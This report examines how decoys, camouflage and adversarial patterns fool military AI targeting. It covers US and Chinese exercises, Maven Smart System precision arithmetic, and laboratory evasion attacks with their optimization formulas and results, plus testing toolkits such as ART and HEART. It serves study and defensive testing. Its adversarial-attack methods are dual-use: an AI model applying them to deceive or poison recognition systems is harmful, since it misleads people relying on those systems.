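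| 10th Mountain, Hohenfels, 2025 | Visiting brigade deceived the opposing force | Soldiers with radio sensors, then scouts or drone crews | Fire on three occasions |
| Blackhorse, Fort Irwin, reported in 2026 | Blackhorse tried to deceive visiting brigades | Soldiers who heard or read the fake orders | "Successfully"; no figures |

In all three decoy cases, the visiting brigades were practicing deception and fooled the opposing force, so these were not red-team attacks on a friendly system. Only Blackhorse's operations were, and in those the attacker was the one using AI.

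These exercises therefore don't show that $30 decoys beat military AI, or that AI would have done better than the soldiers. An image model in the scouts' place at Hohenfels might well have labeled the inflatables as howitzers, since it would have learned to identify howitzers by their shape. But the radio tip would not have made that error more likely unless the model's designers had included the tip in its input. In Louisiana, software that received only the false signals would have had no more information than Geronimo's soldiers did. All of this is speculation until someone tests a model and a scout on the same decoys.

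The 101st hopes AI can help the defending side. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop that when the division's electronic sensors detect something, it can check with drones, other signal collection, and "AI and human analysis" before shooting. The division published no results for this process. Modern War Institute's *False Targets, Real Survivability* argues that the spread of cheap attack drones, precise missiles, and weapons with automatic target recognition creates a need for "good enough medium-fidelity decoys". It is reasonable to expect such decoys to work against machines, but these rotations did not test that.

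People will probably do less of the visual checking. The commander at Hohenfels said in October 2026 that the number of drones in a rotation had risen from about 400 to almost 2,000, and soldiers can't watch that much video closely. *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that deception is becoming a primary task for the Army's uncrewed vehicles. Models are already taking over more of the checking in exercises with the Pentagon's Maven Smart System. As that continues, the same decoys will become a test of AI.

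### Why exercise lessons are weak evidence

None of these cases had a control group. Nobody repeated the Louisiana battle without decoys to see how much artillery Geronimo would have wasted anyway. At Hohenfels, nobody reported trying an emitter without a howitzer, so the claim that it would have failed is a sensible but untested prediction. Comparing the two rotations doesn't solve the problem, because the brigades, opponents, terrain and season all differed.

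The people who reported the successes had a stake in them. Stultz, Sylvia, Glonek and Armstrong commanded the units that did the deceiving. Three of the four were brigade commanders in "transforming in contact", an Army initiative to try out new equipment during rotations. General Randy George, then the Army's chief of staff, brought nearly a dozen reporters to Louisiana while he was seeking more flexible funding from Congress. Geronimo's commander, Lieutenant Colonel Mason Thornal, admitted errors such as staying in one place until a drone appeared overhead, but in the published interviews he doesn't confirm the 50 percent figure or explain why his unit fired without looking.

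Exercise rules affect the results too. Fort Irwin prohibits covering the laser sensors on vehicles with camouflage nets, which makes concealment harder than it would be in war. This could also mislead an AI test, because a model might learn to recognize the sensors instead of the vehicles. Opposing soldiers cannot capture or tamper with visiting units' signals-intelligence equipment under the rules, and the center simulates some intelligence aircraft instead of flying them. Senior trainers often adjust how hard the opposing force fights to suit the visiting unit's skill, so a brigade's success may partly reflect an easier opponent.

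Better records would help with some of this, but the Army does not systematically collect data from its training centers. In Modern War Institute's *A Clearer Mirror*, Army officers Jon Bate and Theo Lipsky describe building a dataset of 56 battles at Fort Irwin from more than 500 documents. The battles were not independent, and the officers had no measure of the opposing force's intensity. As early as 1986, the congressional auditor GAO recommended that the Army find out whether it could afford to collect objective data there. Grossman's 1995 RAND briefing, *Conducting Warfighting Experiments at the National Training Center*, concluded that experiments at the center could give important qualitative insights but that a single experimental rotation would yield quantitative data of limited use.

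Secrecy also limits the record. The 3rd Infantry Division declined to give details of its decoy command post, and the 101st would not discuss specific techniques for spotting decoys. *Unique Army unit shares lessons learned* (Collins, 2025), the Army's summary of the 10th Mountain rotation, reports that drones observed 90 percent of the brigade's fire missions but gives no results for the decoys. Commanders have little reason to publicize a decoy that nobody shot at, and an enemy could learn from the disclosure.

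The Army shows signs of taking a more careful approach. *Black Jack Soldiers, Operational Evaluation Command drive Learning at Speed* (Yano, 2026) reports that the Army's Operational Evaluation Command took part in a recent armored rotation at Fort Irwin. Professional evaluators could answer many questions just by counting every decoy a brigade sets out, including those the enemy ignores.

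## Exercises in which AI does the sensing or targeting

American units practice deception in one set of exercises and AI-assisted targeting in another, and public accounts rarely describe exercises that combine the two. The US military's main AI targeting software, Maven Smart System, has been used in exercises since 2020. Officers have released figures on its speed, but very little on how often it makes errors or how often an opponent could cause them.

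### What Maven Smart System does

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to search drone video with computer vision, because analysts could not keep up with the footage. Maven Smart System, developed mainly by the software company Palantir, grew out of that project. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes how the Army uses the system to go from an image to a strike.

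Data first come in from satellites, drones and other sensors, through more than 179 feeds according to GZERO Media (2026). Computer vision models then search the images and highlight objects that look like military equipment. Analysts review the highlighted images, and the staff narrow the list to lawful targets, rank them and assign them to firing units. The software sends each request up the chain of command for approval. After a strike, analysts examine new images and store their damage assessment in the same system.

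A decoy is meant to fool the model in the second step, which decides whether something is a tank. Many of Maven's other tools do not recognize objects. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson explains that large language models speed up the processing of targets but do not find them in images. *AI in Audacious Training* (NATO Allied Command Transformation, 2026) describes planners using NATO's own version of Maven to draft exercise storylines and propose moves for the opposing side. An exercise can therefore make heavy use of Maven without testing whether it can tell a tank from an inflatable decoy.

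### The inflatable tank in Scarlet Dragon

The Army's 18th Airborne Corps, a headquarters in North Carolina whose units deploy at short notice, developed Maven Smart System through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The exercises start with simulations and end with units firing live rounds at practice targets.

In the first exercise, in late 2020, soldiers and Marines used an algorithm and commercial satellite images to find an inflatable tank in the open, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. The system passed the location to a Marine missile unit, which struck the inflatable. Passing the target took 743 minutes, but by 2024 the corps could do it in less than one minute.

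This counted as a success in the exercise because the inflatable stood in for a real tank. In a war, the same detection would have been a false alarm, and the missile would have hit a decoy. The result is a small piece of evidence that a recognition model can accept a decoy as a real target, although the developers may have tuned the algorithm to find that particular inflatable. If developers retrain a model on exercise images in which inflatables are labeled "tank", they teach later versions to mistake decoys for tanks. Nobody has reported that this happened with Maven.

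Probasco found that soldiers watched the algorithms critically. In one case they noticed that changing weather had hurt an algorithm's performance and worked with the developers to improve it. Operators also switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall. This suggests that operators can catch failures caused by bad weather, which they can see and which tends to spoil many detections at once. Decoys are harder to notice. When an algorithm detects a good one, the operator sees a box around something that looks like a tank and has no obvious reason to distrust it.

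The published accounts of Scarlet Dragon describe practice targets, with no opponent trying to fool the recognition step, and they report results on speed and manpower. Probasco reports that about 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that drew on more than 2,000. If "performance" means the number of targets a cell can process, decoys would improve the score. *Scarlet Dragon links military, industry to test artificial intelligence for warfighters* (St Clair, 2025) describes a later round, in December 2025, in which troops tested drones and counter-drone systems and shared targeting data through Maven.

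### What decoys do to a targeting list

Speed is a poor substitute for an error rate, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an enemy has 40 vehicles in an area and sets out 60 decoys, and a detector flags 90 percent of the vehicles and 50 percent of the decoys. The targeting list then contains 36 real vehicles and 30 decoys, so its precision is 36/66, or 55 percent.

More generally, if there are V vehicles and D decoys, and the detector flags a share r of the vehicles and a share f of the decoys, then

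precision = Vr / (Vr + Df)

The table varies only f. It assumes that the detector makes no other false alarms, and that the attacker has 30 missiles, aims each at a different flag chosen at random, and always hits. All the figures are illustrative.

| Share of decoys flagged | Flags on the list | Real vehicles on the list | Precision | Vehicles destroyed by 30 missiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys present | 36 | 36 | 100% | 30 |
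| 10% | 42 | 36 | 86% | about 26 |
| 50% | 66 | 36 | 55% | about 16 |
| 90% | 90 | 36 | 40% | 12 |

The detector finds 90 percent of the vehicles in every row, so a test that measured only recall would show no damage from the decoys. A test without decoys could not measure f. The enemy can make up for poor decoys by buying more of them. Bringing precision down to half takes 72 decoys when f is 50 percent and 360 when f is 10 percent.

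There is reason to expect f to be high for a decoy the model has never seen. Will Roper, then the US Air Force's acquisition chief, said in FlightGlobal (2020) that an AI shown something new is forced to make a choice and, unlike a person, cannot tell that the choice is shallow. For example, a model that has learned only the labels "tank" and "truck" has no label for a rubber tank.

Human review should improve precision, which rises from 55 to 71 percent if analysts keep all 36 vehicles and reject half of the 30 decoys. How many decoys they reject probably depends on how long they can look at each one. According to Probasco, Army leaders hope to reach 1,000 decisions an hour about whether to choose or dismiss a target. That rate allows 72 seconds per decision if the members of a 20-person cell split the work evenly and do nothing else, but only 3.6 seconds if every decision has to go through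 one officer. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus 2026), a review of Manson's book on Project Maven, quotes an officer on agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." An analyst working at that pace may reject far fewer than half of the decoys.

The arithmetic also leaves out what happens after the attacker fires. At Hohenfels, the inflatable howitzers and emitters did most of their damage by getting the opposing artillery to fire and reveal its position.

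### How accurate Maven is without an opponent

The 90 percent recall in the example is generous. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, cites tests in which Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. The summary does not describe the test images or mention decoys, so these figures are at best a rough baseline.

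A week into Maven's first combat trials, the algorithm was identifying people, vehicles and buildings with about 80 percent accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. But in Kraus's account of the early deployment in Somalia, more than half of Maven's detections were wrong. Both could be true if the first figure is closer to recall and the second refers to precision.

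Changes in terrain did much more harm. Manson told The Wire China that algorithms that had become good enough in the desert fell to 30 percent accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green and the objects were different. In Ukraine they failed to recognize objects in snow, and detection scores dropped to between 10 and 30 percent. Scores recovered after companies retrained the algorithms on new satellite images, including pictures of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, but the retraining took time.

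No enemy planned these failures, but they are the same kind of failure that the somersaulting Marines exposed, on a larger scale. In Ukraine, the algorithms could not tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off. A wreck that stays on the targeting list acts as a decoy without any extra effort by the enemy.

During a live American raid, however, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen, according to Kraus. Concealment that works on people may fail against a model, and vice versa. A single case is little evidence of how often models detect people whom human screeners miss.

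Recognition from small drones and boats seems to be further behind. Manson said in March 2026 that automatic target recognition had not been successful on the autonomous drones the US was developing, though algorithms could sometimes recognize a Chinese destroyer. On vessels with a single camera, even a drop of sea spray can interfere with tracking.

### Capstone 2025 and Warfighter 26-03

Of the exercises in the public record, the Air Force's Capstone 2025 has the most careful design. A battle lab at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada ran it as the last event of its 2025 experiments. American, British and Canadian personnel tried out Maven tools for dynamic targeting, meaning attacks on targets that planners had not scheduled in advance. Henley's *Capstone 2025* reports that the organizers used the same scenario, targets and air tasking orders every day for five days while they made the environment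 more complex. Military Times' *Air Force experiments with using AI to seek combat targets* (2025) describes a four-day event by the same unit, in a simulated battle space, where AI gave targeting teams recommendations in real time.

Operators at Capstone noticed early on that a tool called Maverick was making flawed targeting recommendations. They changed its settings to tell it what to prioritize, and its recommendations became more accurate as the experiment went on. The Air Force published no error rate from before or after the change.

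Even so, the improvement is hard to interpret. The scenario stayed the same, so the operators may have tuned the tool to one set of targets. A new scenario on the last day would have tested this. The problem also concerned what the tool recommended attacking, which is separate from whether a model had recognized the targets correctly.

The simulated enemy at Capstone reacted to events, and the operators had to deal with bad weather and a shortage of aircraft. Henley describes no attempt to deceive the recognition step. Because the targets were the same every day, the organizers could have tested deception by adding decoys on some days and not others. This would have given them the control group that the Army's decoy battles lacked.

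V Corps, an Army headquarters responsible for operations in Europe, used Maven in March 2026 during Warfighter 26-03, a simulated defense of NATO's eastern flank. Blanco (2026), in *The Brain of the Battlefield*, calls the software a "digital spotter" that flags enemy vehicles and equipment in surveillance video. Blanco reports faster decisions, but no error rate and no attempt to deceive the system. It is also unclear how much image recognition the models did in the exercise. If the simulation sent Maven the positions of enemy units directly, without generating images, the exercise did not test the computer vision.

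Major Jeffrey Wilson, an officer from the corps, warned that AI tools may produce inconsistent or unusable outputs if a unit has not set them up to match the way it operates. His warning concerns reliability. Testing whether an enemy could deliberately cause such outputs would require a different exercise.

### Ivy Mass tested the network

The Army's largest published effort to attack its own new command software took place in April and May 2026 during Ivy Mass, an exercise at Fort Carson, Colorado, and a nearby maneuver site. The 4th Infantry Division brought a prototype of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), the network and software that the Army wants commanders to use to share information and direct a battle.

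The division had already practiced working without its network in the exercise Ivy Sting 4. Soldiers lost contact with the division's cloud computing, tracked the battle locally, and found a simulated jammer, which they destroyed with mortars. Defense One (2026) reported that the next step would be to bring in a red team to attack the system further.

Engineers from the Army's C5ISR Center, which develops communications and sensing equipment, supplied one part of the attack. *Emulating the invisible threat* (Feeney, 2026) describes their device, which sits in the cable between a vehicle and its communications equipment. It imitates the effects of jamming on satellite and 4G and 5G cellular links without transmitting anything, so the Army can repeat the test without disrupting civilian networks. Soldiers had to work out whether they were facing a broken cable, a hardware failure or an attack,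 and then switch to backup communications. The team recorded what the soldiers tried and how well it worked, and reported network faults to the vendors.

This part of the assessment attacked the radio links, and Feeney mentions no attack on an AI model. The engineers wanted to know whether data would take another route and whether commanders could keep control of the battle.

Other teams had a broader task. The U.S. Army's *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale* describes a live opposing force and a separate red team that used cyber and electronic warfare attacks to find vulnerabilities for the Army to correct. Breaking Defense (2026) counts 11 cyber red team units, whose targets ranged from network gaps to WiFi passwords. It is unclear from these accounts whether any of the teams also attacked AI software. A cyber team that got into the network might have been able to alter the data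 reaching a model, but nobody has reported this.

Attacks on the links that carry sensor data still matter to AI-assisted targeting. If jamming cuts off a drone's video, a model may miss a vehicle it would otherwise have recognized easily. Jamming can also make decoys more effective by blocking a second sensor. An inflatable tank that looks real to an ordinary camera might look wrong to a thermal one, but the model can't detect the difference if the thermal image doesn't arrive. Ivy Mass would have been a good place to test decoys and jamming together, and to compare the resulting target list with the opposing force's real positions.

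The main figure from Ivy Mass is the number of reports about overcoming communications interference, which rose to hundreds from two or three in a typical exercise. The increase shows that soldiers got much more practice, but not how often they kept their communications working, because more jamming or more encouragement to report it would raise the number.

### A decoy trap in the Gobi Desert

The most direct claim that decoys fooled AI-assisted targeting in a large exercise comes from China. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) describes a night battle at the Zhurihe training grounds in the Gobi Desert.

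The Blue Force, which plays the enemy in Chinese exercises, fired on the Red Force's artillery and seemed to destroy it. When Blue's guns began to move to avoid return fire, the exercise controllers stopped the battle and revealed that more than half of Blue's firing units were already out of action. The Red commander explained that he had set out decoy guns along with "professional stand-ins", which imitated the signatures of units and troops. Blue had given away its positions by firing at them.

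This is almost the same trap that the American brigade set at Hohenfels. Singer and Graham's statement that the decoys tricked Blue's "sensors and AI-assisted targeting" would make it more relevant to AI, but they do not describe the software, explain what it recognized, or say how many decoys it flagged. They also give no date for the exercise, and the explanation they attribute to the Red commander is about the decoys. Geronimo's soldiers fell for a simpler version of the trick in Louisiana, with no reported use of a model, so the outcome at Zhurihe is not enough to tell whether the AI, its operators or both made the mistake.

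The account is best read as reporting that deception beat a force that had some AI. It is still the closest published match to the situation Western armies have reason to worry about, but it would be much more informative if it included a count of the flags Blue's software raised.

### What Chinese military writers say about deceiving AI

The Chinese military's published ideas go beyond decoy guns. According to Singer and Graham, its newspaper, *PLA Daily*, argued in May 2025 that the most reliable way to defeat an enemy's AI is to attack its data, algorithms and computing power at the same time.

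Attacks on data include poisoned training examples and false sensor readings. For example, coatings and emitters could give a vehicle the radar signature, heat signature and even engine vibration of a different type. Attacks on algorithms use inputs that exploit a model's weak points or trigger fruitless searches. Attacks on computing power range from strikes on data centers to floods of electromagnetic noise that tie up scarce processors. The plan combines what NIST's catalog calls evasion and poisoning with ordinary electronic and physical attack.

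Chinese authors have made parts of this argument. In *The Risk and Opportunity of Adversarial Example in Military Field* (2022), Chen of the Chinese Aeronautical Establishment argues that inputs designed to fool deep learning models could delay an opponent's "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Chen treats this as a risk to any military that uses such models, which presumably includes China's. A January 2026 *People's Daily* article, summarized by Chinascope, describes AI-powered electronic warfare that makes opponents waste firepower on decoys while the real force exploits gaps in their defenses.

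Chinese writers also worry about their own side being deceived. In April 2025, *PLA Daily* warned that commanders could become dependent on technology. It proposed adding deception to simulations so that officers practice spotting and overriding bad advice from a machine. Later commentary suggested that instructors watch when officers overrule a wrong algorithm and have them explain why. This comes closer to friendly-force red teaming than the Zhurihe battle does, and it could usefully measure the share of wrong recommendations that officers catch. But these are proposals, and Singer and Graham report no results from them.

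They think China's military is already putting its ideas about deceiving AI into practice. One of their examples is an August 2023 drill in which an air force drone regiment mixed real and fake targets to train pilots to tell them apart. The article does not say that a model did any of the sorting, and armies trained people to spot decoys long before they had AI. The camouflage nets and inflatable radar vehicles with moving parts that the article describes Chinese companies selling are similarly ambiguous evidence, because they also work on human observers. The doctrine is good evidence that Chinese officers are thinking seriously about deceiving AI, but much weaker evidence that they can do it.

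Singer and Graham recommend giving American opposing forces AI-enabled reconnaissance and deception equipment and including real and fake targets in every major exercise. The case for this holds regardless of China's progress, because an army that plans to rely on Maven needs to know how the software handles any adversary's decoys.

### Why so few cases have numbers

Secrecy explains part of the gap. Kraus notes that the Pentagon classifies Project Maven's budget and for years has exempted the project from public records requests. Probasco left out details of Maven Smart System because the military was still using it in operations. She mentions that a contractor, MORSE Corporation, continuously tested and evaluated the system during development, so the Pentagon may well have error rates, and perhaps results against decoys, that it has not released.

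Scarlet Dragon ran on a 90-day cycle in which companies brought new software and soldiers tried it out. General Michael Kurilla, who then led the corps, judged progress by how efficiently it could find and strike targets. This was a sensible way to develop a product quickly, but it gave nobody much reason to spend an exercise making the product fail, especially when some of the companies were competing for the same work.

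Measuring the effect of decoys also takes more instrumentation than timing a target pass. To fill in the table above from a real exercise, evaluators would need to know where every vehicle and decoy was when each image was taken, and which of them the sensor could see. They would have to save the model's flags before analysts edited the list, then record what the analysts accepted and what the unit fired at. Without these records, they could not tell whether a missile was wasted because of the model, the analyst or an old satellite image. Manson found that Maven's developers struggled to say whether their algorithms were better than people, partly because they had no human baseline. DARPA planned to record some of these human decisions in its own field experiments.

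Better instruments would not necessarily improve the public record. The share of decoys that a detector flags is one of the most useful numbers a military could learn about its targeting software, but publishing it would help an enemy choose which decoys to buy.

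## Laboratory attacks on military image recognition

Exercises seldom produce an error rate for AI under attack, but laboratories publish many. Defense researchers can publish these rates because they mostly attack detectors that anyone can download, using images that are not secret. They also control the conditions, so they can run the same picture through the same model with and without an attack, which gives them a baseline that exercises lack. Most of these experiments are less realistic than exercises because the attack is carried out entirely on a computer.

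### Evasion as an optimization problem

An evasion attack in the laboratory is a search for the change to an image that makes the model's error as large as possible, within set limits. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, a study of how to protect detectors that look down on cars, write the problem in its standard form:

maximize L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, with δ in Δ

Here x is the image, as a grid of numbers, and δ is the attacker's change to it. The model f turns the altered image into an output, and y is the correct answer. The loss L grows as the output gets further from y. Developers train a model by adjusting its parameters to make the loss small, while the attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the image to make the loss large. An attacker who wants to hide an object usually searches for the change that most reduces the detector's confidence score, which is the same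 kind of problem.

The set Δ contains the permitted changes. Some researchers let every pixel change, but only slightly, so that people don't notice. In a patch attack, pixels can take any color, but only inside a small area. Without such limits, an experiment would prove little, because an attacker who can repaint the whole image can erase the truck.

A computed pattern works because many tiny effects add up. Suppose a truck covers 10,000 pixels, and the permitted change to any one pixel can move the truck's score by only 0.00002. An attacker who knows which way to change each pixel can make every change lower the score, for a total drop of 0.2. The score then falls from 0.62 to 0.42, below an alert threshold of 0.50. If the attacker changes each pixel in a random direction, most of the effects cancel, and the typical total is 0.00002 × √10,000, or 0.002. Real models don't add up pixels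 this neatly, but the example shows why a random pattern is a good control. Comparing the two patterns separates the drop in score caused by computing the pattern from the drop caused by putting any odd pattern on the truck.

For the large models used in practice, the search is not guaranteed to find the worst possible change. A successful attack therefore shows that the worst case is at least that bad, but a failed one may only mean that the attacker searched poorly. Wang and colleagues give the example of JPEG compression, which researchers had proposed as a way to clean altered images until others broke it with attacks designed around it. When DARPA describes laboratory results as an upper bound, it means a limit on what an opponent with less access could achieve in the field, not a limit on the worst case.

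### Why a physical pattern has to work on average

A digital attacker can compute a new δ for every image. Someone who paints a truck gets one pattern, and the drone's pilot decides where to look at it from. The attacker therefore has to maximize the average error over the views that the drone might get:

maximize the average of L(f(t(x, δ)), y) over t, with δ in Δ

Each t is one set of viewing conditions, such as a distance, an angle and a light level. In this method, called expectation over transformation, a computer draws many sets of conditions at random, applies each to the pattern and averages the scores. The average usually covers many background images as well. The limits in Δ also become tighter, because a printer can't reproduce every color and a distant camera blurs fine detail.

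A pattern optimized for its average effect across several conditions can't do better in any one of them than the best pattern for that condition alone. Suppose pattern A cuts a truck's detection score from 0.62 to 0.05 when the drone is directly overhead at noon, but only to 0.60 in three other conditions. Pattern B cuts it to 0.43 in all four. With a detection threshold of 0.50, A hides the truck in one condition and B hides it in all of them. Their average scores are close, at 0.46 and 0.43, so a reader needs the results for each condition to see this difference.

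The attacker also has to guess which conditions to include. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) added simulated weather to the search, hoping to make their patches more robust. This did not reliably help and could make the search less effective.

### What defense laboratories have found

Early work concentrated on adversarial patches. In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020), researchers at TNO, the Dutch applied research organization, placed patches on large military assets in drone imagery. A patch covering a small part of an object could stop a detector from finding the object at all, and the researchers called this a realistic alternative to traditional camouflage.

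*The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* (Van Etten, 2022) came from IQT Labs, part of a nonprofit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. Van Etten built 24 patches to disguise cars, trucks, buses and vans, but the patches were on average 24 percent easier to detect than the vehicles underneath. A defender could therefore look for the patches instead.

Researchers have since moved toward patterns that cover the whole object and look less out of place. Two such experiments come from Carnegie Mellon University and the Army Research Laboratory. Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026) recolored cars in aerial photographs for *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*. Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues (2024) altered the surfaces and shapes of simulated cars for *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead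 Image Vehicle Detection*.

*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, describes an attack on person detection that uses a pattern resembling military splinter camouflage. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), a study led from TNO, Stein, Eker and colleagues tested a detector on military vehicles under ordinary camouflage, without computing an attack.

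Most of these researchers score a detector by average precision (AP), which combines precision and recall across all confidence thresholds into one number from 0 to 1, or 0 to 100 percent. AP50 counts a predicted box as correct if it overlaps the true box by at least 50 percent, and stricter versions average the results over overlap requirements from 50 to 95 percent. When there are several types of object, researchers average AP across the types and call the result mean average precision (mAP).

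| Experiment | Detector | Images | Access level | What the attacker could change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | 728 aerial photographs with cars | White box | The car's color and texture | AP50 fell from 98.3% to 18.3% |
| Yeghiazaryan and colleagues | RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv5 | Simulated aerial images of cars | White box | The car's whole surface, in any pattern | 96% of detected cars disappeared |
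| *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* | YOLOv10 | Computer-generated people | White box | Clothing, in a fixed set of colors | AP fell from 0.70 to 0.26 |
| Stein and colleagues | GroundingDINO | 303 photographs of camouflaged military vehicles | None used | Foliage, nets and multi-spectral camouflage | mAP fell from 86.6% to 56.8% |

Yeghiazaryan and colleagues calculate the 96 percent by counting the cars that the detectors found before the attack but missed afterwards, subtracting any that became visible because of the attack, and dividing by the number found before the attack.

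These results can't be used to rank the attacks, because the tasks and measures differ. Comparisons within each experiment are more useful. Fang and colleagues also recolored the cars to match their immediate surroundings, as a soldier painting a vehicle would, without using a detector. That reduced AP50 only from 98.3 to 92.4 percent, so nearly all of the 80-point fall in the table came from optimizing against the model.

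Painting the car to imitate something common in the scene, such as a house or a tree, had a greater effect. AP50 then fell to 77.2 percent without optimization and to 27.5 percent with it. This approach is also more practical, since a moving car would otherwise need repainting for each new background.

Fang and colleagues wanted camouflage that would also escape human notice, which would answer Van Etten's objection. They asked people which of three methods best matched a car to a reference area. Participants chose the new method 53 percent of the time when the car imitated its surroundings and 85 percent when it imitated a common feature of the scene. But the questionnaire marked the car's location with a box, and participants judged how well the colors matched, so the results are weak evidence that an analyst searching the whole picture would overlook the car.

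The Fraunhofer experiment has a particularly good control, in which people wore random patterns of the same type in the same colors. This gave the baseline AP of 0.70, so the fall to 0.26 is due to the arrangement of the shapes. Coverage also mattered, because when the researchers pasted similar patterns over parts of people in ordinary photographs, even the best one lowered AP only from 0.45 to 0.39.

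#### Ordinary camouflage with no attack on the model

The TNO result is the most relevant to armies, because every army already has camouflage nets and can cut branches. Stein and colleagues trained their detector on 360 pictures of 15 types of uncamouflaged vehicle. Camouflage lowered its score by about 30 points, although nobody had designed the camouflage to fool software.

Most of the vehicles remained easy to see in these close-up, ground-level pictures, but similar ones were hard to tell apart, so the lost points mainly reflect wrong labels. A wrong label can be worse than a missed vehicle, because a detector that confuses one tank with another could mark a friendly tank as a target. The camouflaged vehicles included the Russian T-90, the German Leopard 2 and the American M1A2.

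The researchers then used a generative image model to add artificial camouflage to some of the training pictures. This raised mAP on real camouflage from 56.8 to 69.9 percent, recovering a little under half of the loss, without hurting performance on uncovered vehicles. Adding plain black bars to the training pictures instead raised mAP to 62.6 percent. The bars look nothing like a camouflage net, so a good part of the benefit came from training the detector on partly hidden vehicles.

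The fix did not improve detection of multi-spectral camouflage. The image model drew convincing branches and nets but rendered this camouflage poorly, and the detector's score on it fell from 75.4 to 70.9 percent, though the drop may be due to chance. After the researchers tuned the image model on 14 real examples, the detector reached 76.5 percent, or 79.8 percent with more artificial pictures. As with the Marines' cardboard box, retraining helps most with disguises that developers can anticipate.

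These attacks targeted ordinary cameras, but researchers have also attacked infrared detectors. *AdvDyn* (2026), which China's National University of Defense Technology helped fund, describes a patch whose infrared appearance can change to suit the background. It reports a 95.59 percent attack success rate and a 60.51 percent reduction in AP. The two measures give different figures for the same attack, so a headline number is hard to interpret without knowing which measure it uses.

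### The tools that testers use

Testers can use existing software to run these attacks. IBM began the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a free software library, in 2018 and contributed it to the Linux Foundation in 2020, according to VentureBeat. IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* lists four threats that the library covers: evasion, poisoning, extraction and inference. In an inference attack, the attacker works out private facts about the training data.

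*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the paper that introduced the library, catalogs more than a dozen attacks, along with defenses and measures of robustness. For one of these measures, empirical robustness, the tester records how small a change to the input is enough to cause a wrong answer.

IBM developed ART further under DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) program. GARD's other partners included Google Research, MITRE, Two Six Technologies and the University of Chicago. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks* describes the program's other public products, including Google's self-study material on common defenses and APRICOT, a collection of data on patches in real settings. Bruce Draper, the program manager, wanted developers in the military, the rest of government and private companies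 to use them.

GARD also had a testbed, Armory, where researchers could run attacks against competing defenses under the same conditions. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) describes the setup of the program's seventh evaluation. The target was a Faster R-CNN detector, retrained to find only vehicles and pedestrians in a driving simulator. Attackers could alter green rectangles in the simulated scenes in any way, since the rectangles took up little of the view. The evaluation used AP50, a measure of detection accuracy, to assess how much the attacks degraded the detector's performance.

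GARD used software to paste the patches into finished images. The 2024 paper placed its patches inside the simulator, which drew them as part of the scene. Pasting allows a fair comparison between defenses because every defense is tested on the same pixels, but it shows much less about how a patch would look to a camera in sunlight.

#### JATIC, HEART and the Natural Robustness Toolkit

Research tools may not suit an official test program. Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* (2024) describes Pentagon testing as fragmented, with programs building separate tools that might not work together. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) set up the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) to supply common tools. These follow shared software rules called MAITE, so a tester can swap in another model, image set, attack or measure without rewriting the rest of the test.

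IBM contributed HEART, a selection of ART's methods for Pentagon testers. It organizes attacks by whether someone could carry them out physically, what kind of change they make, and whether they are white-box or black-box. These categories cover the attack limit and the access level, both of which a reader needs to interpret any result. HEART also records information about each assessment and has a version for people who write little code.

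Kitware, a software company, built the Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK), which simulates how weather and sensors degrade images and measures how a model's performance changes. It does not simulate deliberate attacks. The toolkit grew out of research with the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency comparing human and machine vision. In 2024 Kitware was starting a second phase of JATIC work on NRTK and another toolkit, with a one-year award of $2.2 million.

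The two projects' teaching examples score a detector against its own detections, which could mislead a careless user. In HEART's *DoD Tutorial*, a fictional Pentagon test engineer runs a detector on five drone images and gets a perfect mAP of 1, because the "correct" answers are the detector's own confident detections on the same images. NRTK's *Demonstrating Fog/Haze Perturbations* uses a similar method and explains that its purpose is to measure how well a detector maintains its performance, whether or not the original detections were right.

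A test of a military system needs people to label the real objects, because scoring a detector against its own earlier detections ignores objects it missed even in clear conditions. Suppose an image contains 40 trucks, and a detector finds 24 of them in clear air and 18 of the same 24 in haze. It keeps 75 percent of its detections, but its recall in haze is 18 out of 40, or 45 percent. A worse detector that finds the same ten trucks in both conditions would keep 100 percent and appear perfectly robust.

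### Why testers need haze as well as attackers

Bad weather exposes the same weakness as the Marines' somersaults. NRTK's *Haze Simulation Module* explains that developers train many outdoor models mostly on clear pictures. Haze lowers contrast and softens edges, so it can make these models miss objects or report them with less confidence. The effect is greatest for small targets. Haze is also far more common than enemies with printed patterns, and an enemy can wait for hazy weather to act.

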